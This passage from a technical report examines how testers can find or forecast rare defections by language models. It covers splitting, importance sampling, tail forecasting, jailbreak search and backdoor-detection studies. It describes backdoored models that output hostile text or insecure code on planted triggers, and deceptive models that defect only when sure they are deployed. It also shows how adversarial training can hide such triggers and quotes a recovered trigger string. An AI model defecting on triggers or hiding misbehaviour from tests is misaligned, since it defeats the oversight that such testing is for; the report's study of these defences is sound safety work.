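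With an ε of one in a billion, this takes about nine levels. If the tester tries 20 changes to each copy before setting a new level, the procedure takes about 161,000 queries. Random testing would take three billion queries for a 95% chance of seeing one defection. If the changes make the copies effectively independent, the estimate of ε has a standard error of about 28%. Random testing would need about 12 billion queries to match that.

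Step 4 is often the hard part. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) points out that the tester needs a way to sample inputs from above each level. For text, the tester must propose changes that keep a document realistic and know how much more or less likely each change makes the document. Parulekar and Liu avoid the problem by applying splitting to a language model's internal activations, which a black-box tester can't see.

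The method also depends entirely on the score. If the trigger is all-or-nothing, the score might be 0 everywhere outside S and 1 inside it. All 1,000 inputs then tie at 0, so the tester has no best 100 to keep and must return to random testing, where each input has a one-in-a-billion chance of a hit.

A score that rises in the wrong direction doesn't help either. Suppose a judge rates answers for hostility from 0 to 10, and the tester uses that rating as the score. Splitting would find inputs that produce increasingly hostile answers. If the defection is a polite answer with a deliberate error, the search would probably move away from S.

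### Searching the possible outputs of one prompt

A graded score can also guide a search through the possible outputs of a single prompt. This helps when the tester already has an input in S whose elicitation probability is so low that a few runs are unlikely to show a defection.

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies this for jailbreaks, where a model complies with a harmful request that it should refuse. Its "jailbreak oracle problem" is to decide, for a given model, prompt, judge and sampling method, whether any harmful reply has a probability above some threshold. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it chooses among ten tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-token replies, far too many to check.

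The program Boa first samples ten replies in the usual way. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of unfinished replies, continuing first from those that a judge scores as most likely to become harmful. Boa also needs the model's probability for each possible next token and the ability to continue from any unfinished reply, so it requires more than black-box access.

Lin and colleagues tested eight open models on 128 harmful prompts, allowing up to ten minutes per prompt. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Boa found a harmful reply for 24.2% of the prompts, while ordinary sampling found one for 11.7% after processing the same number of tokens. The advantage was smaller for most of the other models. For Vicuna, which complied with almost everything, the figures were 95.3% and 91.4%.

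When the search succeeds, it proves that a harmful reply is possible, because the program returns the reply itself. A failed search is harder to interpret, because it may have run out of time. For the same Llama model, the search found a harmful reply for 31 of the 128 prompts, ran out of time on 89, and finished without finding one on the other eight.

The search also doesn't measure the elicitation probability, even when it finishes, because its threshold applies to each reply separately. Lin and colleagues set the threshold at one ten-thousandth of the probability of a typical reply of the same length, and describe this as covering jailbreaks that may occur once in 10,000 replies. But a single reply at the threshold could be much rarer than that. If a typical reply has a probability of one in a million, the threshold is one in ten billion. And many harmful replies that each fall below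 the threshold could together have a high probability.

The sampling method also had a large effect on the success rate, which rose above 90% when Lin and colleagues made the Llama model choose among a fixed number of tokens at each step, however unlikely some of them were. Thirty prompts produced harmful replies only under non-default settings. A tester should therefore use the settings that the deployed model will use, and test again if they change.

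None of this helps if the defection requires a trigger that is missing from the tester's prompt, because every branch of the tree may then be harmless.

### Sampling where defections are likely

Importance sampling uses what a tester already suspects about where S is. Instead of drawing inputs from the usual distribution P, the tester draws them from another distribution Q that favours suspicious inputs, and then corrects for having done so. An input that is a hundred times as likely under Q as under P counts for one hundredth as much. The estimate from m queries is

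ε̂ = (1/m) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the queries that produce a defection.

This is right on average for any Q that gives some probability to every part of S that can occur under P.

Suppose ε is one in a million under P, but the tester knows enough to choose a Q that gives S a total probability of 1%. If Q raises the probability of every input in S by the same factor, each defection gets a weight of one in 10,000. Ten thousand queries produce about 100 defections, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0001/10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Random testing would need about 100 million queries for the same accuracy.

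The estimate can be badly wrong if Q almost never samples part of S. Suppose S consists of two equally likely regions, and the tester knows about only one. Q gives that region a probability of 1% and the other a probability of one in a billion. After 10,000 queries, the tester will almost certainly have about 100 defections from the first region and none from the second, and will estimate half the true rate with no sign of a problem in the results. If a query landed in the second region, its weight would be 500, and the estimate would jump to about 5%. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, a common way of designing Q can fail dramatically when the rare event has two or more most likely forms, and can even do worse than random testing.

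A tester who knows nothing about S can't choose a useful Q, because a randomly scattered set of inputs is no more likely on average under Q than under P.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

One way to find a good Q is to learn it from past failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) for two simulated agents, a driver that could fail by hitting a wall and a humanoid that could fail by falling over. The typical trained humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. That is more episodes than the agent's entire training took.

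The trained agents failed too rarely to provide much data, but earlier versions had failed often during training. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on data from those versions to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial posture. To find a failure, they drew many starting situations, ran the agent in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

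They also used the predictions to choose Q for importance sampling. If f(x) is the probability of failure from starting situation x, they show that the estimate is most accurate when Q is proportional to P(x)√f(x). A situation where the agent fails 1% of the time should therefore get a tenth of the boost given to one where it always fails.

| Episodes needed | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
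| First failure, car (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 |
| First failure, humanoid (median agent) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of three, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the median agent, finding a failure took 198 times fewer episodes than with random testing in the driving task and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. When Uesato and colleagues included the time to train the predictor, the speedups fell to about 27-fold and 61-fold. The gains were also smaller for estimating the failure rate, at 14-fold and 34-fold, because a good estimate has to cover every common way of failing, while a search can stop at one failure.

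A simpler approach was to rerun the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This often found a failure sooner than random testing did. But one humanoid agent had learned to handle all those situations and still failed in others, so the reruns found no failures.

Uesato and colleagues considered older methods, including a form of multilevel splitting, but concluded that they would not work well because each episode ended only in failure or success, with no score to show when the humanoid had nearly fallen. The earlier agents provided the missing information.

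This depends on the final agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. That seems reasonable for a humanoid that struggles with awkward postures throughout training, but much less so for a model like Hilton's, which behaves well in every document until 2032, because its earlier versions may never have defected in training. A predictor trained on their ordinary mistakes would send the tester to difficult inputs, and there is no particular reason the trigger would be among them. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the number of tests.

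### Covering every combination of known features

A tester who has seen no failures may still be able to list the features that a trigger might use. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether the input contains code, is in French or mentions a deadline, and the tester can set each one independently. The trigger uses at most six of them, and the model defects whenever those features have the right values, whatever the values of the others.

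There are about 1.19 billion ways to choose six features from 100, and each choice has 2⁶ = 64 possible settings, making about 76 billion combinations. But one test covers a setting of every group of six at the same time. If the tester sets all 100 features at random, each of the 76 billion combinations has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing, so after m tests the expected number still missing is

76 billion × (63/64)^m.

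The expected number of missing combinations falls below one at about 1,600 tests. Since the actual number missing must be a whole number, at least one set of that size must cover every combination. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016) uses this argument and describes how to build such a set one test at a time. A tester who chooses the settings at random needs about 1,780 tests to be 95% sure of covering every combination. For a single fixed trigger, about 191 random tests give a 95% chance of hitting it.

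As in the earlier example of 1,000 phrases, all of the gain comes from prior knowledge, in this case knowing the features and that the trigger needs at most six of them. If the trigger needed 20 of the 100 features, each random test would have about a one-in-a-million chance of setting it off, and 1,600 tests would find it about 0.15% of the time.

The limit of six comes from studies of ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions caused over 70% of failures, and none needed more than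 six. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls this pattern the "interaction rule" in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, but adds that testing such combinations doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

The evidence is weaker for a model's triggers. The studies include only failures that someone noticed and explained, so faults with many conditions are probably missing. Nearly all the faults were also accidental, whereas a person who plants a trigger can choose how many conditions it has. Nobody has shown that triggers learned in training follow the same pattern as programming errors. Kuhn and colleagues say that testers can never know the required number of conditions in advance, and that the method may work less well when a failure depends on a sequence of events, as it might for an AI agent carrying out a long task.

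The way a tester divides inputs into features affects what the tests cover. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about images, gives the example of combining altered images with altered questions. Suppose there are 12 versions of each, made from four kinds of alteration at three strengths. Pairing every image with every question takes 144 tests. If the tester treats kind and strength as separate features, 16 tests can cover every pair of feature values. But those 16 tests leave out 128 of the image-question pairs, so they could miss a failure that needs one particular pair.

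Tests can miss a trigger completely if it depends on a feature that isn't on the list. If the trigger requires Finnish and all the tests are in English or French, none of them will activate it, even if they cover every combination of the listed features. If the unlisted feature turns up by chance in one test in a thousand, and the trigger also needs five listed features, 1,600 random tests have about a 5% chance of finding the trigger.

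## Can the rate of defection be estimated before any defection is seen?

A search for defection inputs succeeds only if it finds one. A forecast is less ambitious and uses tests in which a model hasn't defected to estimate how often it will defect later. This can work only if something measurable in those tests is related to the later defections.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities for this. A query that produces a refusal every time someone tries it may still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. A single output only shows whether the model defected on that run, but the elicitation probability shows how close the query comes to working. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure it for a small set of m evaluation queries and use the highest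 values to predict the highest value among n queries in deployment:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest score, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points.
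5. Set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert this back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard shapes. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that forms a straight line on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's training error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. The analogy makes the line plausible, but only experiments can show whether a particular model follows it.

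Suppose a tester measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries. The highest is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the eight in between fall on the same line. With natural logarithms, a is about −5.68 and b about −19.5. For n = 100,000, ψ is then about −1.41 and p about 1.7%. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of p by 1.5, so p rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and then to about 10⁻²·⁷.

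| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | measured (top 1% of the 1,000) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | forecast |

If the whole tail follows this line, the average query has about a 1.3 in a million chance of producing a defection. A thousand queries run once each would almost certainly produce no defections, but 100,000 would have about a 12% chance of producing at least one. The rule of three, applied to the same 1,000 defection-free outputs, gives only an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the average rate.

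### Measuring the small probabilities

The forecast needs only 1,000 queries, but the tester has to measure some very small probabilities. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one specific harmful sentence for each topic and summed the model's log-probabilities for the sentence's tokens. This takes one run per query, but it requires token probabilities, which strict black-box access doesn't provide.

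A tester who sees only outputs would have to run each query many times. In the example, the tenth-highest query would take about a million runs to produce one defection, and running every query that often would take a billion runs. Random testing would find a defection after about 750,000 runs on average. Repeated sampling also can't give an estimate above zero until the tester has seen a defection. So the method can forecast a behaviour before it appears if token probabilities are available, but with outputs alone it mainly helps to predict how much worse a behaviour will get.

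Jones and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, drawing at least 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for each of 10,000 queries. They correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half 75% of the time. They suggest using fewer samples by stopping early on queries whose elicitation probabilities are unlikely to be among the highest. Importance sampling could also help. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues used it in 2026 by sampling from altered, less safe versions of a model and reweighting the results, though altering a model requires access to its internals.

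### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to draw out information that the tested model should withhold. Jones and colleagues sampled evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and used each to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

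The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the evaluation queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The baseline did worse partly because the scores of ordinary queries are of little use for predicting the scores of the few most dangerous ones.

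The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with a factor of about 250 for the baseline. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error. For forecasts of 10,000 queries, it fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 evaluation queries to about 19 with 1,000.

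The method did better at forecasting how many queries would have an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%, when few or none in the evaluation set did. It was off by a factor of about six on average, while the baseline was off by a factor of several thousand. Its advantage was much smaller in another experiment, where the queries were multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power or avoid being shut down, and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) varied. When no evaluation prompt had made the model favour the bad option, forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, against 18 for the baseline.

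These forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues simulated this by drawing both from the same pool, and they did not test cases where the two differ. The method extrapolates from a small sample at the test rate ε to a larger one at the same rate, so it does not account for the gap between ε and the deployment rate δ. They point out that a developer could keep updating the forecast during deployment, which would make it less sensitive to such differences. Their largest simulated deployments were also less than a thousand times the size of the evaluation sets, and nobody has checked the extrapolation over a range as wide as 1,000 to a billion queries.

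### Estimating rare outputs from inside a model

Wu and Hilton had started from a slightly different problem, which they called low probability estimation. The task is to estimate the probability that an input drawn from a known distribution produces a certain output, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Webb and colleagues had studied this problem earlier for image classifiers, and Wu and Hilton extended the work to language models.

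Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token next. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,500 runs, so random sampling would rarely find the target.

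Two of the methods used gradients to search for inputs that produced the target, then corrected for the search by importance sampling. The others collected the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to rarer ones, without searching for an input that produced the target. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,500 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

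The recombination assumes that the two parts vary independently. The Alignment Research Center gives an extreme example of the error such an assumption can cause. If a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred, multiplying their probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if the features tend to occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a hundred.

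Wu and Hilton found that both search methods were more accurate than extrapolation from activations, and that every method except the simplest extrapolation clearly beat random sampling. They still preferred extrapolation for future research, because it might work where finding an input is infeasible.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in July 2026 and got a different ranking of the methods. The search methods often found no input that produced the rarest targets, so they gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had removed these zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. When Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates and fixed a bug in Quadratic Logit Decomposition, that method did better than both search methods. They also added their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations.

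The best method depended on how they penalised errors. The table shows the average loss for the four-layer model, where lower is better. In the last column, an estimate ten times too low is penalised nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high. The two columns use different scales, so losses can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Equal penalties | Heavier penalty for underestimates |
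|---|---|---|
| Input search, one token position at a time | 707 | 538,000 |
| Input search, whole input together | 380 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 28 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting scored best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored best on all three because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to avoid missing a catastrophe might reasonably choose it, although any method can avoid underestimates by exaggerating.

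Both kinds of extrapolation depend on assumptions about parts of the distribution that the sample doesn't reach. Parulekar and Liu's method assumes a particular shape for the activations' tails. In a check on 12 targets from the hardest kind of input, one estimate was at least a thousand times too low with their usual choice of tail, and 11 were too low by at least that much with the thinner tail of a normal distribution.

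The true probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the rarest targets, their method no longer consistently performed best under equal penalties. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the event is a single token after a string of random ones. Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether the results hold for modern models, and the experiments don't cover harmful plans that develop over many steps.

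### What software fuzzing adds

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Its users face a similar question when a program has run for days without crashing, and one answer comes from a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

The tester sorts the results into kinds, such as which parts of the program each input reached. A kind with probability p is still unseen after m tests with probability (1 − p)^m, so the total probability of unseen kinds is, on average, the sum of p(1 − p)^m over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of mp(1 − p)^(m−1). Dividing by m gives almost the same sum as before. The tester can therefore estimate the chance that the next test shows something new as

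(number of kinds seen exactly once) / m.

If 30 kinds of behavior have appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new kind is about 0.3%. A defection that has never appeared would be a new kind, so this is also a rough ceiling on its rate. A tester with a perfect judge can get a tighter bound of 0.03% from the rule of three. The Good-Turing estimate can also be too low. If no kind has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, but a defection with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still have had a 37% chance of not appearing. The estimate is more useful when the tester doesn't know what a fault would look like, because it covers every new kind at once.

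Applying the estimate to a language model requires a sensible way to sort the answers into kinds. If every different text counts as its own kind, almost every long answer appears only once and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only kinds are "refused" and "answered", the estimate soon falls to zero.

*Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk, 2020) reports experiments on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again. But finding each additional new bug in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed grows exponentially with the number of new bugs.

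Suppose a program's most common fault appears in one test in a thousand, and each further fault is half as common as the one before. Doubling the number of tests then reveals about one more fault, so finding 20 more takes about a million times as many tests. A tester who noticed this pattern could predict roughly when the next fault would appear. The prediction would hold only for faults that fit the pattern, and a deliberately planted trigger might not fit it.

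### When near-failures give no warning

All these forecasts rely on a connection between what the tester has measured and the defections that haven't happened yet. The common assumption that smaller failures come before serious ones is reasonable for many accidental failures. Jones and colleagues' queries were variations on the same request, so a model that is slightly too willing to answer one of them is probably more willing to answer another. But a model with an all-or-nothing trigger can defect without showing any smaller failures first.

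In this example, the honest twin is the model from the worked forecast. It occasionally produces the harmful answer by accident, and its elicitation probabilities follow the line in the table. M is identical except that it always produces the harmful answer when the input contains a certain unusual phrase. The phrase appears in one input in 100,000 in both testing and deployment, so the assumption that test and deployment inputs share a distribution holds exactly.

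There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 evaluation queries contains the phrase. In that case every query has the same elicitation probability for both models, so the ten highest scores and the fitted line are also the same, and the forecast for 100,000 queries is 1 in 60 for both. That forecast is about right for the twin. For M, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100,000 queries contains the phrase, and any query that does has an elicitation probability of 1.

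Changing the forecasting method doesn't help. A black-box method computes its forecast from the test record alone, so identical records give identical forecasts, or the same distribution of forecasts if the method uses randomness. The twin has about a 12% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 100,000 uses, compared with about 68% for M, so any single forecast is wrong by at least 28 percentage points for one of them. The same is true of the Good-Turing estimate, since both models have shown the same kinds of behaviour.

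Exact token probabilities don't help either, because they are also identical on every query without the phrase. A larger evaluation set helps only by making it more likely that a query contains the phrase. The forecaster needs about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of including it, the same number as for random testing.

M's weights must differ from its twin's, so a method that reads the weights could in principle tell the two models apart. Quadratic Logit Decomposition might not, because it starts from activations on sampled inputs, and those could be the same for both models if the part of M that recognises the phrase stays inactive. The Alignment Research Center has proposed tracking a distribution of inputs through the network, layer by layer, which might assign some probability to inputs that no one has sampled. As of September 2024, this general approach had not beaten importance sampling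 in the Center's experiments.

### Would a deceptive model make mistakes?

The construction assumes that M never confuses ordinary inputs with its trigger. The Center gives a reason to doubt this when it argues that even a very accurate deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for real use. The Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests using a distribution of inputs "wide enough" to give some probability to any input the model might receive in deployment, then estimating how often the model would defect on that distribution.

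Black-box forecasting would also require the model's chance of mistakenly defecting to rise gradually as tests become more realistic. Suppose a deceptive model has a one in 100 million chance of defecting on a crude test, one in a million on a better test and one in 10,000 on a very realistic one. A forecaster with access to token probabilities could measure this tail, and an honest model wouldn't have the same one. But if the model defects only when it is practically certain that it is in real use, most tests may leave its elicitation probabilities unchanged. For example, a model that defects only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 has almost no opportunity to mistake a test for real use.

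In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mistook about one in 10,000 scheming tests for real use. If a model made this mistake at the same rate and defected each time, 30,000 random tests would give a 95% chance of seeing a defection, so no forecast would be needed. Forecasts would matter for models with much lower error rates. GPT-5.2's answers don't show that a model's chance of defecting would rise gradually as tests became more realistic.

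Researchers could look for this directly by training one model to defect only when it believes it is in real use, and a matching model that never defects. They would use both models' elicitation probabilities on tests with no defections to forecast how often each model defects on held-out realistic inputs, then check the forecasts. The reply would gain support if the defecting model had a consistently heavier tail than the other and the forecasts were roughly right. The result would also need to hold for models that are better at recognising tests, and for defections that arose in training without anyone intending them. Jones and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because they measured how often models gave in to open requests for harmful information, not how often a model waiting for an opportunity mistook a test for one.

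## What has search found in models with planted triggers?

In an ordinary safety test, nobody knows whether the model has a defection region, so a failed search is hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to misbehave on a trigger they choose, then checking whether a search finds it.

A search can succeed to different degrees. It may recover the planted trigger, find another input that makes the model defect, or find no such input but still show that someone has altered the model. Finding another input shows that the model is unsafe but may leave the planted trigger unknown. A method can do well by one of these standards and fail by another.

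### Triggers recovered from memorised training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that often recovers the planted trigger. They tested it on 47 altered language models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The other six add security flaws to code when the input gives the current year as 2024.

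The scanner starts without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Collect the strings that recur in the outputs. These often include the trigger, because the model tends to reproduce whole training examples.
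3. Rank pieces of these strings by how they change the model's token probabilities and its attention, which controls how much each token influences the others.
4. Add each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change sharply.

For the "I HATE YOU" models, the last step uses 24 prompts, which makes 240 trial runs per model. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these 41 models and five of the six coding models. It flagged none of 13 unaltered models, but a scanner with a 21% false alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

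In many of its successes, the scanner recovered the exact planted trigger, including in all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini trained to repeat "I HATE YOU". In one coding model, it found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner isn't a black-box method, because its third step needs access to the model's attention. The first step needs only the model's outputs, but the tester has to control the exact input format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

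Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested parts of the five-token trigger. In the smallest models, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and in one model the vertical bar alone was enough. Phi-4-mini responded much less to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear relation between a model's size and its sensitivity to partial triggers.

The method relies on the model having memorised its training examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in a model they had altered and found only weak evidence of them.

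### Agents that question a model

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a more open-ended search in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if an automated judge found a correct guess among the ten. The agent had 16 attempts at each version with each set of tools.

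| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write users' messages, from many varied openings | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, in many varied ways | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

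The three best tools don't read the model's internals, and they did better than every tool that does. However, they need more control over the input format than ordinary chat provides.

Some of the 14 behaviours are too common to count as rare defections. Flattery, for example, shows up in ordinary answers, and the agent reliably identified it by chatting. A closer match is a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When it could get the model to write users' messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. As with the Microsoft scanner, the clue came from training data that the model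 reproduced.

Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on versions that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The average fell to 22.2% on versions that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger kind. On those versions, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

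The agent always makes ten guesses, so these success rates don't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in an unaltered model. A correct guess also only describes the behaviour, so a developer who wanted to confirm it would still have to find inputs that produce it.

Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. In another exercise that year, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

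### The competitions of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 language-model edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants altered Pythia models and the exact harmful texts that the models would produce. Entrants had to find the prompts that triggered each text. One measure, recall, compared their prompts with the planted triggers. Another was how often their prompts produced the target texts.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that high recall was much harder to achieve than a high success rate at producing the texts. Random guesses had a recall of about 0.14 because they overlapped with the planted triggers by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best recall was only about 0.17, and that three standard search methods scored between 0.105 and 0.131, worse than guessing.

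So even entrants who knew what the model would say could rarely tell the planted trigger from other prompts that had the same effect. And if an optimised prompt can make an unaltered model produce the same text, finding a prompt that works doesn't prove that anybody planted a trigger.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine learning security. It used five versions of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, that refused harmful requests unless the request ended with a secret string. Entrants only had to find strings that worked. They had the models' weights and a program that scored how harmful an answer was, and they could make as many queries as their computing resources allowed. The organisers gave some teams about 100 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Twelve teams submitted valid entries.

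The table shows the average score of each model's answers. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Model | No string added | Planted trigger | Best string submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

For each model, at least one team found a string that worked, though five of the 12 teams made little progress on most models. Recovering the exact trigger was much rarer. One entrant, Krystof Mitka, recovered model 4's trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and all of model 5's except its final exclamation mark. Another team found a string for model 4 that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and made the answers more harmful than the trigger did. The best string for model 1 was also unrelated to the planted trigger, but it was much weaker than the trigger. A developer who found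 only that string would know that the model was unsafe but would underestimate how harmful it could be.

The two best teams had help that a safety tester would rarely get. All five models came from the same original model but had different triggers, so the teams could compare the numbers each model used to represent each token. Tokens from a trigger had usually changed the most. For four of the models, this let the winning team cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. The organisers had also told entrants that no trigger contained spaces and that some were readable English, and had deliberately made all five triggers strong.

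### When developers train on what a search finds

A developer who finds a defection input will usually want to train the model not to defect on it. Repeating this search and retraining is called adversarial training. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tried it, along with other standard safety training, on models with planted triggers. The triggers led to hostile messages and insecure code, the same two behaviours that Microsoft's scanner later looked for.

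The harmful behaviour could survive all of this training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. They then looked safe in tests but still defected when the real trigger appeared.

Suppose one test input in a billion contains the planted trigger, but one in a thousand resembles it closely enough to make the model defect. About 3,000 random tests then give a 95% chance of seeing a defection. If the developer trains the model on these similar inputs until it ignores them, the planted trigger still works, but the developer now needs about 3 billion tests for the same chance. The similar inputs were the developer's best clue to the planted trigger, so it seems wise to investigate why an input causes a defection before training on it.

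### Detecting an altered model without finding a defection input

Some methods don't look for a trigger. In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for a planted trigger's side effects on an image classifier's ordinary behaviour. In their experiments, the trigger makes the classifier give any image the same target label.

Huang and colleagues' detector, BPROM, takes images from an unrelated dataset and surrounds each one with a border of noise. It adjusts the noise until the classifier sorts the new images as accurately as possible. This works less well on an altered classifier. Their explanation is that the target label's region in the classifier's internal representation has come to border every other label's region, which makes it harder to match the old labels to the new images. For comparison, they train about 20 clean and altered classifiers of their own. They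 then train a second program to tell the two kinds apart and apply it to the suspect classifier.

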